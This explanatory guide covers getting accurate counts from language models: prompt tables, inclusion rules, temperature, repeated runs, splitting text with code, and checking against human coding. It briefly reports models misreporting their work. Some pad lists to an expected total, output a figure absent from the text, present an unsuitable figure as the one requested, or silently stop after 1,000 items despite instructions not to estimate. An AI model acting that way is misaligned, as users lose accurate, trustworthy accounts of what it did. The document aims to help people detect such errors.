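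> The attached file contains interviews with 30 participants, numbered 1 to 30. Count the participants who complained about the cost of the service. Count each participant once, even if they complain several times or the transcripts use both a name and a number for them. Include participants who say the price was too high or that they struggled to pay. Exclude neutral remarks about the price, the interviewer's words, and complaints a participant reports on behalf of someone else. First make a table with one row for every participant, including those who did not complain. Write "yes", "no" or "cannot determine" in each row, and copy word for word the sentence that supports each "yes". Then give the number of rows marked "yes" and the number marked "cannot determine". If part of the file is missing, tell me which part and do not give a total.

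Each addition deals with a different error:

| Addition | Error it addresses | Error that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a number | "several" or "many" | a guessed number |
| Unit of counting | counting complaints instead of people | overlooked people |
| Inclusion rule | counting neutral remarks about the price | a misapplied rule, or a case it doesn't cover |
| Treatment of duplicates | listing "Maria" and "participant 7" separately | a duplicate, if nothing the model received links the two |
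| Item list before the total | skipped participants and invented quotations, which become easy to spot | a complaint missed in a row marked "no" |
| "Cannot determine" | a forced "yes" or "no" | a confident wrong answer, or too many refusals |

The row for every participant is probably the most useful addition. If the user asks only for participants who complained, a skipped interview looks the same as an interview without a complaint. In a table of 30 numbered rows, a missing row 23 is obvious. If row 23 is there but is wrongly marked "no", the user has to read the interview to find the mistake.

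Writing the list first also gives the model something to add up, which helped in Ait Hou and colleagues' study. But a model can still miscount a correct list, so it is worth counting the "yes" rows by hand, which takes a minute for 30 participants.

The prompt doesn't mention an expected total. If only ten participants had complained, "List the 12 participants who complained" would encourage the padding described in *Padding to k*.

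### How much an inclusion rule helps

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) measured the effect of clearer rules. The three authors, all doctoral students, classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, as did 13 models. One task was to decide whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics. The students' agreement on this task was only about 0.27 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

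The team then rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. The students and the models classified the same texts again. Agreement among the students rose to 0.64, and agreement between the students and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64.

The students had written the new rules and already seen the texts, which may explain part of their improvement. The models had neither advantage, so their improvement is better evidence that the rules helped. Two small models from 2024, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complex for them. Nakamura and colleagues also found that explicit classification rules mattered more than techniques such as giving the model a role (for example, "you are an expert researcher").

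Agreement can rise without the count becoming more valid. Anyone can apply the rule "count a participant if the transcript contains the word *cost*" and get the same result every time, but the rule misses a participant who said "I couldn't afford it".

### When the data don't contain the answer

*Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) compares precise and vague wording in questions about Indian mutual funds. The questions were about figures such as returns and inflows, not counts, but they show what happens when a precise question is put to unsuitable data.

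The researchers wrote 22 questions, each in one precise and two vague wordings. They gave the models either a single figure with an ambiguous name or all the candidate figures with clear labels. For 14 of the questions, the single figure wasn't the one the user wanted. The three main models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B, then gave these results:

| Data supplied | Wording | Wrong answers |
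|---|---|---|
| One ambiguous figure | precise | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| One ambiguous figure | vague | 70 of 84 (83%) |
| All figures, labelled | all three wordings | 7 of 126 (6%) |

Precise wording was associated with fewer errors, but clear data made a much larger difference. Part of the gap between the wordings comes from strict scoring, because the researchers marked an answer wrong if the model said what its figure measured but didn't mention the alternatives.

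In one case the user asked for the net inflow into equity funds, meaning money invested minus money withdrawn. The data contained only a field called "growth", which held the change in the funds' total assets. GPT-4.1 reported that figure as the net inflow, although it was 2.9 times the true amount. In a separate test, the researchers rewrote the questions to name the required field, and wrong answers fell from 131 to 130 out of 558.

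Some newer models still make this error. When Gemini 3.8 Flash had only the unsuitable figure, 99 of its 126 answers were wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 38 wrong answers, and mostly pointed out that a suitable figure was missing or asked the user a question.

The same thing could easily happen with a count. Suppose a search gives the model passages from only ten of the 30 interviews, and eight of those ten participants complained about cost. The model could answer "8 participants complained" to a precise question about all 30. The instruction to report missing parts of the file might prevent this, but only if the model can detect that it received an excerpt.

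### Instructions to be accurate

Many people add "be accurate" or "don't make mistakes" to a prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, found that such an instruction can backfire. They checked whether 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles, written by ten models, drew broader conclusions than the originals. For example, a summary might turn "the treatment was effective in this study" into "the treatment is effective". The most common change was dropping a quantity, so that a finding about a stated share of patients became one about patients in general.

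One prompt simply asked for a summary. Another told the model "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing". These are the shares of summaries with a broad conclusion, for 100 medical abstracts of which 20 had one themselves:

| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
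| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Overall, the accuracy prompt multiplied the odds of a broad conclusion by 1.90, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.11 to 3.26. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so doubling them less than doubles the share of summaries with broad conclusions. For example, ChatGPT-4o's odds more than doubled when its share rose from 65% to 80%. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes the models as nearly twice as likely to overgeneralise, but only DeepSeek's share came close to doubling.

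The wide interval leaves the size of the effect uncertain, and Claude's results went in the opposite direction. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made inaccuracy more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this. A third prompt, which asked the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, made no significant difference overall.

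The study gives users a reason not to rely on "be accurate", but it tested old models on summarising, so it doesn't show that the phrase makes counts worse. An instruction such as "Copy the sentence that supports each yes" is more useful, because the user can check whether the model followed it.

### When a prompt demands a number

The instruction "Answer with a number only" reliably stops a model from answering "several", but it doesn't make the model count. A model without a reliable total still has to write a number, so a vague answer can become a false exact one. If the model answers immediately, the instruction also prevents it from listing the items first, a step that often makes the total correct.

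Letting a model answer that there is no number should help, but models don't always use this option properly. Thelwall (2025), in *Designing large language model prompts to extract scores from messy text*, collected 1,446 short assessments of research papers, many of which contained no clear score. The prompt asked for the score, from 1 to 4 stars, or −1 if there was none. GPT-4.1-mini answered 72.6% correctly.

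One assessment gave a paper 3 stars and then rated its originality, significance and rigour at 4/5 each. The correct answer was 3, but the model returned 3.6, which appears nowhere in the text. Thelwall deliberately chose difficult texts, and an answer with the right number still counted as wrong if it contained extra words, so the error rate on ordinary documents would probably be lower.

Models can also decline to answer too often. Yadav and colleagues tested a prompt that made gpt-oss-20b compare the question with the data before answering. With the single ambiguous figure, wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 of 53. But the model asked the user a question in 33 cases, up from 1, and plainly correct answers fell from 11 to 0. Even when the data were clearly labelled, it asked a question in 21 of 53 cases.

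"Cannot determine" therefore works better for single items than for the whole count. If the model marks 12 participants "yes" and three "cannot determine", the user can report a range of 12 to 15 and read the three unclear interviews to settle those cases. Nakamura and colleagues propose the same calculation for ambiguous texts, counting them all as "no" for the lower limit and all as "yes" for the upper one. The range is correct only if the model judged the other 27 participants correctly.

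### What temperature does

Before a model writes a token, it gives every possible token a score. Temperature, written T, determines how the program turns these scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(s_i/T) / Σ e^(s_j/T)

Here s_i is the score of token i, and the sum runs over all the tokens. At T = 1 the program uses the scores as they are. A lower T widens the differences between them, so the highest-scoring token becomes more probable, while a higher T makes the probabilities more even.

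Suppose the true count is 47 and the model is about to write its total. It gives "50" a score of 2.3, "47" a score of 2.0 and "48" a score of 1.8. For simplicity, treat each number as one token and ignore all others. At T = 1, the chance of "50" is

e^2.3 / (e^2.3 + e^2.0 + e^1.8) = 9.97 / (9.97 + 7.39 + 6.05) ≈ 0.43

At T = 0.2, the program divides each score by 0.2 first, which gives 11.5, 10 and 9, and the chance of "50" rises to 77%:

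| Answer | Score | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3 | 43% | 52% | 77% |
| 47 (correct) | 2.0 | 32% | 29% | 17% |
| 48 | 1.8 | 26% | 19% | 6% |

Lowering the temperature made the answer more repeatable but less likely to be correct. If "47" had had the highest score instead, the same reduction in temperature would have raised the chance of the model choosing it from 43% to 77%.

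At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs either pick the highest-scoring token directly (greedy decoding) or replace zero with a very small number. Either way, the model in this example would write "50" every time.

Low temperature helps when the right answer is usually the model's most probable one. Suppose that for each of 200 items the model assigns a 95% probability to the correct judgement and 5% to the wrong one. At T = 1, random sampling would make it get about ten items wrong. At T = 0.2, the odds of a correct judgement rise from 19 to 1 to 19^5 to 1, or about 2.5 million to 1, so these errors almost never occur. But if the wrong judgement on an item has the 95% probability, the lower temperature makes that error almost certain.

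### How much temperature matters in practice

In recent tests, temperature usually affected repeatability more than accuracy. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) had three models classify 115 uses of the word "like" in informal British conversation, at temperatures from 0 to 2. They measured agreement between repeated runs with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when two runs are identical.

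- Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave identical labels in every run at temperatures 0 and 0.5, although its labels weren't especially accurate. Its kappa fell to 0.88 at temperature 2.
- GLM-5.1 was right 86% to 88% of the time at every setting up to 1. At 1.5 its kappa fell to 0.74, and 28 of 345 responses failed.
- DeepSeek V4 Pro, in thinking mode, became slightly more accurate between temperatures 0 and 1. At 1.5 both of its runs failed completely.

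The failures came mostly from badly formed output that the software couldn't read, so a very high temperature can ruin an item list even if the model's judgements would have been sound.

Roig's study of invented answers also compared temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1 across 90 combinations of model, text length and hardware. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of them. One of the higher settings was best at avoiding invented answers in 53%, which Roig describes as a reversal. But if temperature made no difference, one of the three higher settings would come first about 75% of the time, so the 53% favours zero, if anything.

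Temperature had a small effect on accuracy, far smaller than the choice of model. At 32,000 tokens, the typical gap between a model's best and worst temperature was about two percentage points, while the best and worst models were more than 70 points apart.

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that temperature mattered much less than the information in the prompt. DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 1,151 answers to physics questions at temperatures 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Its marking error, on a scale where two human markers differed by 0.051, stayed within these ranges:

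| What the model received | Error across the three temperatures |
|---|---|
| No solution | 0.185–0.197 |
| Correct solution | 0.110–0.112 |
| False solution | 0.358–0.369 |

A lower temperature may have a clearer benefit when the model extracts passages. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) had GPT-4o and a Llama model look for contradictory sentences and combined the results of several runs. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 generally made the models return more sentences from documents that contained no contradiction, without improving accuracy. Such false positives would inflate a count unless someone checked them.

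Low temperature may also make a model leave things out. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes extracting information from the same interview transcript ten times at various temperatures. Settings of 0.1 to 0.3 gave more consistent results but sometimes missed nuances, while settings of 0.7 to 1 captured more detail but varied too much. One limitation the interviewee mentioned appeared in only seven of the ten results. These results come from a single transcript, so the settings need testing on other material.

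Peters and Chin-Yee's summaries show the largest benefit from low temperature. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. If half of a model's summaries overgeneralised at 0.7, about 19% would do so at 0. However, they collected only 400 summaries at temperature 0, and they measured how broadly a model worded its conclusions, not whether its numbers were right.

Advice to researchers on temperature differs. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) recommends 0.5 or lower when results have to be reproducible, after finding that some models became less consistent at higher settings. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends trying several temperatures on a small set of texts with known answers. The second approach is safer for counting because it measures accuracy as well as consistency.

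No temperature setting removes the errors described earlier. The models in the Cardiff study miscounted long lists at temperature 0, and those in Ait Hou and colleagues' study miscounted short ones under greedy decoding.

### Variation at temperature 0

Even at temperature 0, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Companies that host models process many users' requests in batches, and the composition of a batch can slightly change the calculations. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, and the choice of sub-networks can also vary between runs. If two possible next tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

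*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature 0 and found that the number of distinct outputs was about 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. These figures are based on exact wording, so two answers with the same total can count as distinct.

When a model repeats a task, the categories it assigns vary less than the wording of its answers. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) had three models sort Germans' written survey answers into categories twice at temperature 0. With no examples in the prompt, Mistral NeMo scored 1.00, GPT-4o 0.99 and Llama 3.2 0.95, where 1 means perfect agreement between the two runs. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to having models rate words, reports that the correlation between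 two runs is usually above 0.96.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) helps explain why some answers vary more than others. It compared models' token probabilities across different hardware and batch sizes. The variation was negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A clear "yes" should therefore stay the same on different hardware, but a borderline answer, or a total with a mid-range probability, may change.

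### Models without a temperature setting

Many current models no longer let users choose a temperature. Chat programs have rarely offered the setting, and it's now disappearing from the interfaces that programmers use:

- OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, from a service that gives access to many companies' models, states that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting.
- A user of OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, posted an error message from a GPT-5 model that accepted only the default value of 1. GPT-5.4 accepts other values only with its reasoning turned off.
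- Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1, because lower values may cause the model to repeat itself or perform worse, particularly on complex mathematical or reasoning tasks.
- According to Vincent Schmalbach, a software developer, Google says that Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores the setting and that future models will reject requests that include it.

Peters and Chin-Yee recommended both Claude and temperature 0 for summarising research, but researchers can no longer follow both recommendations with Claude Opus 4.7. A model that ignores the temperature setting without an error message is worse for researchers than one that rejects it, because they may report a temperature of 0 that had no effect.

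### What agreement between runs shows

Users can still repeat a count, whatever settings the model offers. If two runs on the same text give different totals, at least one is wrong. Matching totals can also be wrong, because the model may make the same error each time.

In the example with 47 items, agreement between runs can mislead a user, because a lower temperature makes the totals match more often but makes each one less likely to be right. If the user runs the count three times independently, all three totals match about 13% of the time at T = 1 and about 46% of the time at T = 0.2. The runs agree on the wrong total, 50, in 99% of the matches at T = 0.2.

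*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) avoided temperature 0 for a related reason. The study needed to know whether a text strongly supported a label, but a model that always picks the top-scoring token will repeat a label even when another scored almost as high. It therefore used temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, so a label that kept appearing did so despite some randomness. Even then, repetition shows only that the model strongly favours the label.

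*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* suggests taking a majority vote over several runs. This reduces random errors but makes systematic ones more frequent. If a model judges an interview correctly in 80% of independent runs, the majority of five runs is correct 94% of the time. If it judges a harder interview correctly in 40% of runs, the majority is correct 32% of the time. In the example with 47 items, a vote over enough runs would almost always return 50.

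Averaging the totals wouldn't give the right number either. At T = 1 the average would be about 48.5, because both wrong answers are too high.

Repeated runs are more useful when the user compares the item lists instead of the totals. Two runs may each report 12 participants but have only ten in common. Together, the lists then contain 14 different people, and the four who appear in only one list are the obvious ones to check.

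Keeping every item that appears in any run finds more of the true items but also admits more false ones. Suppose a true item appears in 70% of independent runs, like the limitation in the interview transcript, and a false one in 20%. With three runs, the choice of rule has these effects:

| Rule | Chance of keeping the true item | Chance of keeping the false item |
|---|---|---|
| Use one run | 70% | 20% |
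| Keep items found in at least two of three runs | 78% | 10% |
| Keep items found in any of three runs | 97% | 49% |

The last rule makes sense if somebody will check every quotation and delete the false items, but the two-out-of-three rule is better if nobody will.

Using several different models may be a better way to find ambiguous texts than running one model repeatedly. Nakamura and colleagues found that their 13 models disagreed much more on texts that divided the three students. They measured disagreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered "yes". On the tasks where the students agreed relatively well, disagreement averaged 0.075 for texts on which all three gave the same answer and 0.250 for the others. For comparison, an 11 to 2 split among the models gives 0.26. Repeated runs of a single model also helped identify ambiguous texts, but less reliably.

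Differences between runs can help a reader find doubtful items, but not items that every run missed. If a tool's search returns the same passages each time, all the runs will miss the same participants, and their totals may agree.

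## Splitting the document and adding up with code

A user can cut the text into pieces instead of repeating a count on the whole text. The model judges one piece at a time and records its judgments as rows in a table, and a program adds them up. The program won't miscount the rows, but any mistakes the model made in them can affect the total.

### The procedure

For the 60-page report and its funders, it works like this:

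1. Cut the text where it already divides, such as between chapters.
2. Give the model one piece at a time, each in a new conversation with the same instructions.
3. Have it write one table row per funder, with the name, the page and a supporting quotation. If a piece has no funders, it should write "none", so that nobody mistakes a failed request for an empty chapter.
4. Combine the tables and merge the rows that refer to the same funder.
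5. Have a program count the remaining rows.

Choosing the boundaries well can make the fourth step unnecessary. For example, the question might be how many of 30 participants complained about cost. If each piece is one participant's whole interview, no participant can appear in two pieces. The model answers one yes-or-no question for each interview, and the program counts the "yes" answers. Repeating a 200-word instruction 30 times adds 6,000 words to the 240,000 words of interviews, or 2.5%.

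Splitting the document improves the total only if it makes the individual judgements more accurate. A model that judges 99.92% of items correctly at any list length has about a 20% chance of judging 2,000 items without a mistake, whether they come in one list or 20. If shorter lists raised its accuracy to 99.99%, the chance would be about 82%. The Cardiff study gives some reason to expect an improvement, because models that judged items correctly one at a time made mistakes on the same items in long lists.

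Short pieces are also cheaper to process. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, calculated the cost of running three open-weight models on rented hardware. Each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a context window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. Users may not see the saving, since companies usually charge a fixed price per token.

### A worked example

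Suppose the report has three chapters, in which the model finds 7, 5 and 6 funders. The combined table has 18 rows. The World Bank appears in chapters 1 and 2. UK Research and Innovation appears under its full name in chapter 1 and as "UKRI" in chapter 3. Two funders therefore appear twice, and the correct total is

7 + 5 + 6 − 2 = 16

A funder named in all three chapters would have three rows, and the program would have to remove two of them. The total depends on how the program merges the names:

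| Merging rule | Total |
|---|---|
| No merging | 18 |
| Merge identical names | 17 |
| Merge identical names and known abbreviations | 16 |

Merging can also combine different funders. If chapter 2 names Kenya's Ministry of Health and chapter 3 names Uganda's, and the model writes "Ministry of Health" both times, the program will treat them as one funder. A program that merges only identical names would miss the UKRI duplicate, wrongly merge the two ministries, and report the correct total of 16 from an incorrect list.

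A model can suggest which names belong together, since it has probably learned what UKRI stands for. With 18 rows, a person can check every suggestion in a few minutes. Keeping the original names in a separate column lets the person undo a bad merge.

### What goes wrong at the boundaries

If a sentence that lists funders runs from one piece into the next, the model may miss a funder or count it twice. To prevent this, Sandlund assigns each item to the piece where it starts, and the model reads past the end of the piece, 200 tokens at a time, until the last item is complete. This rule works well for records with a clear beginning, but it is harder to apply to a complaint that an interview participant develops over two pages.

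Splitting the document can also remove context the model needs. If chapter 3 opens with "The same foundation paid for the second phase", the foundation's name may appear only in chapter 2. Adding the last page of chapter 2 to the chapter 3 piece supplies the name, but it also puts that page's funders in both tables. The page numbers and quotations make those duplicates easy to find. For interviews, putting the participant's number at the top of every piece solves most of the problem.

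Splitting the document and adding up with code doesn't correct an error that the model makes in every piece. For example, a model that treats neutral remarks about price as complaints will do so in every interview. The model can also count inconsistently, because it judges each piece without its earlier decisions. It may count a donated vehicle as funding in chapter 1 but not in chapter 3. Reading a few rows from each piece side by side is a quick way to find both problems.

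### What code can and can't count

Code can count strings and table rows exactly. Bernstein and colleagues needed only a short script to tally journals correctly. But a search for "Figure" misses "Fig. 3", and a search for "art" also finds "party" unless the script matches only whole words.

Keyword search can't reliably count the reviews that complain about price. A search for "price" or "expensive" finds "great price" and "not expensive at all", but misses "I could have bought two elsewhere for this". A person or a model has to read and label each review before code can count the labels.

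Models that can run code don't always divide the work this way. According to *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), a single agent (a model that works in steps with tools) has to search for patterns or print selected parts when a text is too long for it to read. The result may be an exact count of reviews that contain "expensive", but a user who sees that the model ran code could easily mistake it for an exact count of complaints.

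### Recursive Language Models

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, built a system that combines code with calls to a model:

1. A program stores the whole text as a variable in Python, a programming language. The main model receives the question and the length of the text, but not the text itself.
2. The main model writes code that prints a few lines, to see how the text is organised.
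3. It writes more code to cut the text into parts and send each part to a language model with an instruction, such as to label 100 questions by subject.
4. Python stores the replies, and further code combines them.
5. The main model either writes an answer or returns the contents of a variable.

The revised version of May 2026 gives these scores for GPT-5:

| Test | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 with the method |
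|---|---|---|
| Oolong, 131K tokens | 44% | 56% |
| Pairs version of Oolong, 32K tokens | 0.1% | 58% |

The pairs version has 20 tasks. In each, the model must find every pair of users who meet a condition, such as both having asked a question about a place or a number. The score rose to 76% when the models that received the parts could make further calls themselves. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *Context As An External Variable*, the method still scored about 50% at 1 million tokens.

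The rise from 44% to 56% is a better guide to what the method does for an ordinary count than the jump from 0.1% to 58%, which exaggerates the benefit. The larger jump comes from tasks that require listing pairs. In one of them, the system found 131 users who met the condition, which makes 131 × 130 / 2 = 8,515 pairs. A model working alone has to write out thousands of pairs, while a few lines of code produce them almost instantly.

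Much of the improvement may come from code alone. Qwen3-Coder scored 36% on Oolong by itself, 43.5% when it could run code but not call a model on parts of the text, and 48% when it could do both. Without model calls, it had to rely on keywords. Keywords probably work better on this part of Oolong than they would on complaints, because it consists of general-knowledge questions, where words such as "who" and "where" often indicate the category.

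Two of the runs that Zhang, Kraska and Khattab describe show how a count can fail after the splitting has worked. In one, on the task with 131 users, Qwen3-Coder labelled 787 questions in batches, built the list of pairs in code and stored it. It then rebuilt the list several times and finally wrote its own answer, which was wrong, instead of returning the stored list.

In the other run, Qwen3-Coder had to decide which of two categories was more common among 3,182 questions. Its instructions were not to estimate, but the code it wrote stopped after 1,000 questions. The answer was still correct, since a sample of that size is often enough to show which category is larger. If the task had been to count the questions in a category, the total would have been far too low.

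In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated the experiment with two other models, using shorter Oolong texts of up to about 65,000 tokens. DeepSeek v3.2 improved from 0% to 42.1%, but Kimi K2 fell from 86.6% to 60.0%. DeepSeek's 0% is misleading because the model had found the answers but lost marks for writing long explanations instead of using the required format. Formatting may also explain part of Kimi's drop, since the model sometimes returned a line of code instead of the answer. Wang tested each condition on only 20 questions and ran each question once.

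The extra calls take time. On a simple search task, DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds alone and 89.3 seconds with the method, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 85%. So the method is a poor choice for finding a single fact, and it may not help a model that already handles the text well.

### Giving each piece to an agent

Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, tested coding agents, which are models that work with files and run programs. Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, then went a step further. Their main agent writes a script that starts many other agents, each with its own tools and context window. Each agent judges one entry or a small group, and the script combines the results. These are the scores for GPT-5 on the same 199 Oolong questions, with the first three measured by Cao's team:

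| How GPT-5 worked | Score |
|---|---|
| Received the whole text | 59.2% |
| Recursive Language Models | 64.4% |
| Coding agent | 71.8% |
| Script that starts other agents | 81.4% |

The texts ranged from 1,000 to 4 million tokens, and about three in ten were too long for GPT-5's context window, which must have lowered the first score. The last method scored 89.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of GPT-5.

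Questions with numerical answers remained harder. GPT-5 scored 69.3% on them, compared with more than 86% on questions about labels, users and comparisons. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to Oolong's scoring rule, which marks down near misses. These answers are still wrong, though, and since a script did the adding, the agents probably mislabelled some entries.

If a model writes a new script for each run, the script may also split the text well in one run and badly in the next. Ehrlich and Blackman (2026), in *LCM*, therefore replaced it with a fixed program. The model supplies the instruction and the answer format. The program then makes one call per item, checks the format of each reply, retries the ones that fail, and marks any that keep failing. They use ordinary code to add up the results because they found it more suitable than another model call.

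This design should prevent the error of stopping at 1,000 questions, provided the input file contains every item. The format check can confirm that the model answered "yes" or "no", but not that the answer was right. Ehrlich and Blackman report that their coding agent, Volt, beat Claude Code on part of Oolong at every length from 32,000 to 1 million tokens when both used Claude Opus 4.6. They work for Voltropy, which makes Volt, so an independent comparison would be useful.

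### Training a model to split the text

Another option is to train a model to divide the work without code. Sandlund gave a small version of Qwen3.6 two tools, one to read part of a document and the other to start a copy of the model with a new task. Each copy could hold only 8,000 tokens. For most counting tasks, the model learned during training to halve the document repeatedly until each copy had a short piece, then pass the results back up and combine them.

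These are its scores on Oolong questions, next to those of GPT-5.4 reading the whole text:

| Document length | 10K | 20K | 40K | 80K | 160K | 320K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3.6 | 60.6% | 54.0% | 53.5% | 56.1% | 46.4% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.8% | 66.6% | 60.0% | 53.9% | 55.6% | 47.9% |

Sandlund describes the small model as equal to GPT-5.4 above 40,000 tokens. It was nine points behind at 160,000, but with 30 questions per length, the gap could be chance. Matching GPT-5.4 isn't enough for a reliable count. On counting questions alone, the trained model scored 45% at 10,000 tokens and 40% at 320,000. Sandlund attributes the errors on long documents to labelling and merging mistakes that build up as the number of pieces grows.

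In a test of finding the most common words in a text, the model's score fell from 100% at 10,000 tokens to 18% at 320,000 because it discarded part of the tallies before combining them. If each copy of the model reports only its ten most frequent words, a word that ranks eleventh in every piece is lost, even if it is the most frequent word in the whole document. Keeping the full tallies until they are combined prevents this error.

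Models without this training used the same tools badly. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 sometimes tried to read the whole document at once, or passed the original question to a copy without dividing it. Claude Opus 4.6 divided the document but started so many copies that a test of 100 questions cost over $300, and it still overcounted. Sandlund didn't formally measure costs but expects the trained model to be cheaper than GPT-5.4, because it is smaller and its work grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

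### Estimating distinct items in fixed memory

To count distinct names exactly, a program has to remember every name it has already met. For millions of names, it can use a sketch instead, which is a small summary from which it estimates the total. Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models*, attached an established kind of sketch, HyperLogLog, to a language model. It works as follows:

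1. A formula called a hash function turns each name into 64 random-looking zeros and ones. The same name always gives the same result.
2. Eleven of these digits select one of 2,048 registers, each of which stores a small number.
3. The program counts the zeros at the start of the remaining digits and adds one. If the result is larger than the number in the register, it replaces that number.

A repeated name changes nothing, because it leads to the same register and the same number. Long runs of zeros are rare, so large numbers in the registers suggest that many different names have gone in. With m registers holding the numbers M₁ to M_m, the estimate for large counts is

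n̂ = 0.72 × m² / Σ 2^(−M_j)

The program merges two pieces of text by keeping the larger number for each register. Song and colleagues divided their data into as many as 256 pieces, and the merged registers were identical to those from a single pass.

The 2,048 registers take up 2 kilobytes, whether the data contain a thousand names or a million. With m registers, the typical error is about 1.04/√m, which is 2.3% here. In a test with a million records, the mean error was 1.6%.

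Song and colleagues also compared the sketch with code that a model wrote and ran, using 1,200 questions that required a decision based on a count or similar figure. With code, the models made the right decision every time. With the sketch, Qwen 3.6 was right 91.1% of the time and Gemma 4 was right 99.3% of the time. But the models wrote 2.2 tokens per question with the sketch, compared with 1,260 for Qwen and 209 for Gemma with code.

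For a report or a set of interviews, an ordinary list is better. It gives an exact total and takes less memory than the sketch for up to about 139 distinct names. The sketch also doesn't store the names, so nobody can check which funders it counted, and it would count "UKRI" and "UK Research and Innovation" as two. The tests avoided the problem of varying names by starting from structured records instead of prose.

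### Whether a model counts with code unprompted

None of these studies measured how often an ordinary chat assistant counts with code when the user hasn't asked for it. The systems all had special tools and usually instructions to use them. The prompt for Recursive Language Models strongly encourages the model to call other models and includes worked examples. Those examples improved the scores and the model's first attempt at splitting the text, even when they were unrelated to the task.

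The closest evidence comes from Lumer and colleagues, who report that the main agent sometimes answered directly instead of writing a script, mostly on longer texts, where a script would have been most useful. How often this happened is unclear, because they state elsewhere in the paper that every run produced a script.

It is therefore safer to ask for the whole procedure explicitly: split the text at the chapter breaks, read and label each piece, save the rows in a table, and count them with code. If the program shows its code and the table, a person can then check several things:

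- Coverage: thirty interviews should give thirty results, and the code shouldn't stop at a fixed number of items.
- Method: the labels should come from reading the passages, unless a keyword search really answers the question.
- Names: sorting the list alphabetically brings many variants together, but someone has to look for abbreviations separately.
- Final figure: the total in the answer should equal the number of rows in the merged table.

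Most of these checks take minutes. Checking the labels takes longer, because someone has to read the passages, including some that the model marked "no".

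## Checking model counts against manual coding

Researchers check a model's labels against manual coding, in which people read the same text and assign categories using written rules, called a codebook. The labels they settle on become the reference standard. Researchers have to compare individual items as well as totals, because errors can cancel out in the total.

### The procedure

Suppose a team wants to know how many passages in a set of interviews complain about cost. The check has six steps:

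1. The team writes the codebook and stops changing it. The codebook sets the unit of counting (here, a passage) and gives examples of what to include and exclude.
2. Two people code the passages separately, without seeing the model's answers or each other's.
3. They discuss the passages they disagree on, and a third person decides any that remain.
4. The model produces its item list under the same codebook, with a location and a quotation for each item.
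5. Someone compares the human and model codes passage by passage.
6. Someone searches the passages that the model rejected for items it missed.

Coders who have read every passage have already done the reading for step 6. Checking the model's list for fabricated quotations doesn't replace this step.

A codebook usually takes several rounds to write. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (Camporese, Massacci and Gong, 2026) describes a typical process with four coders. Each coder first read some of the material alone and came up with categories, and then the group agreed on names for them. The coders labelled their share of the material, wrote formal definitions and went back over their labels. They drew examples of comments that did and didn't fit each category from their disagreements.

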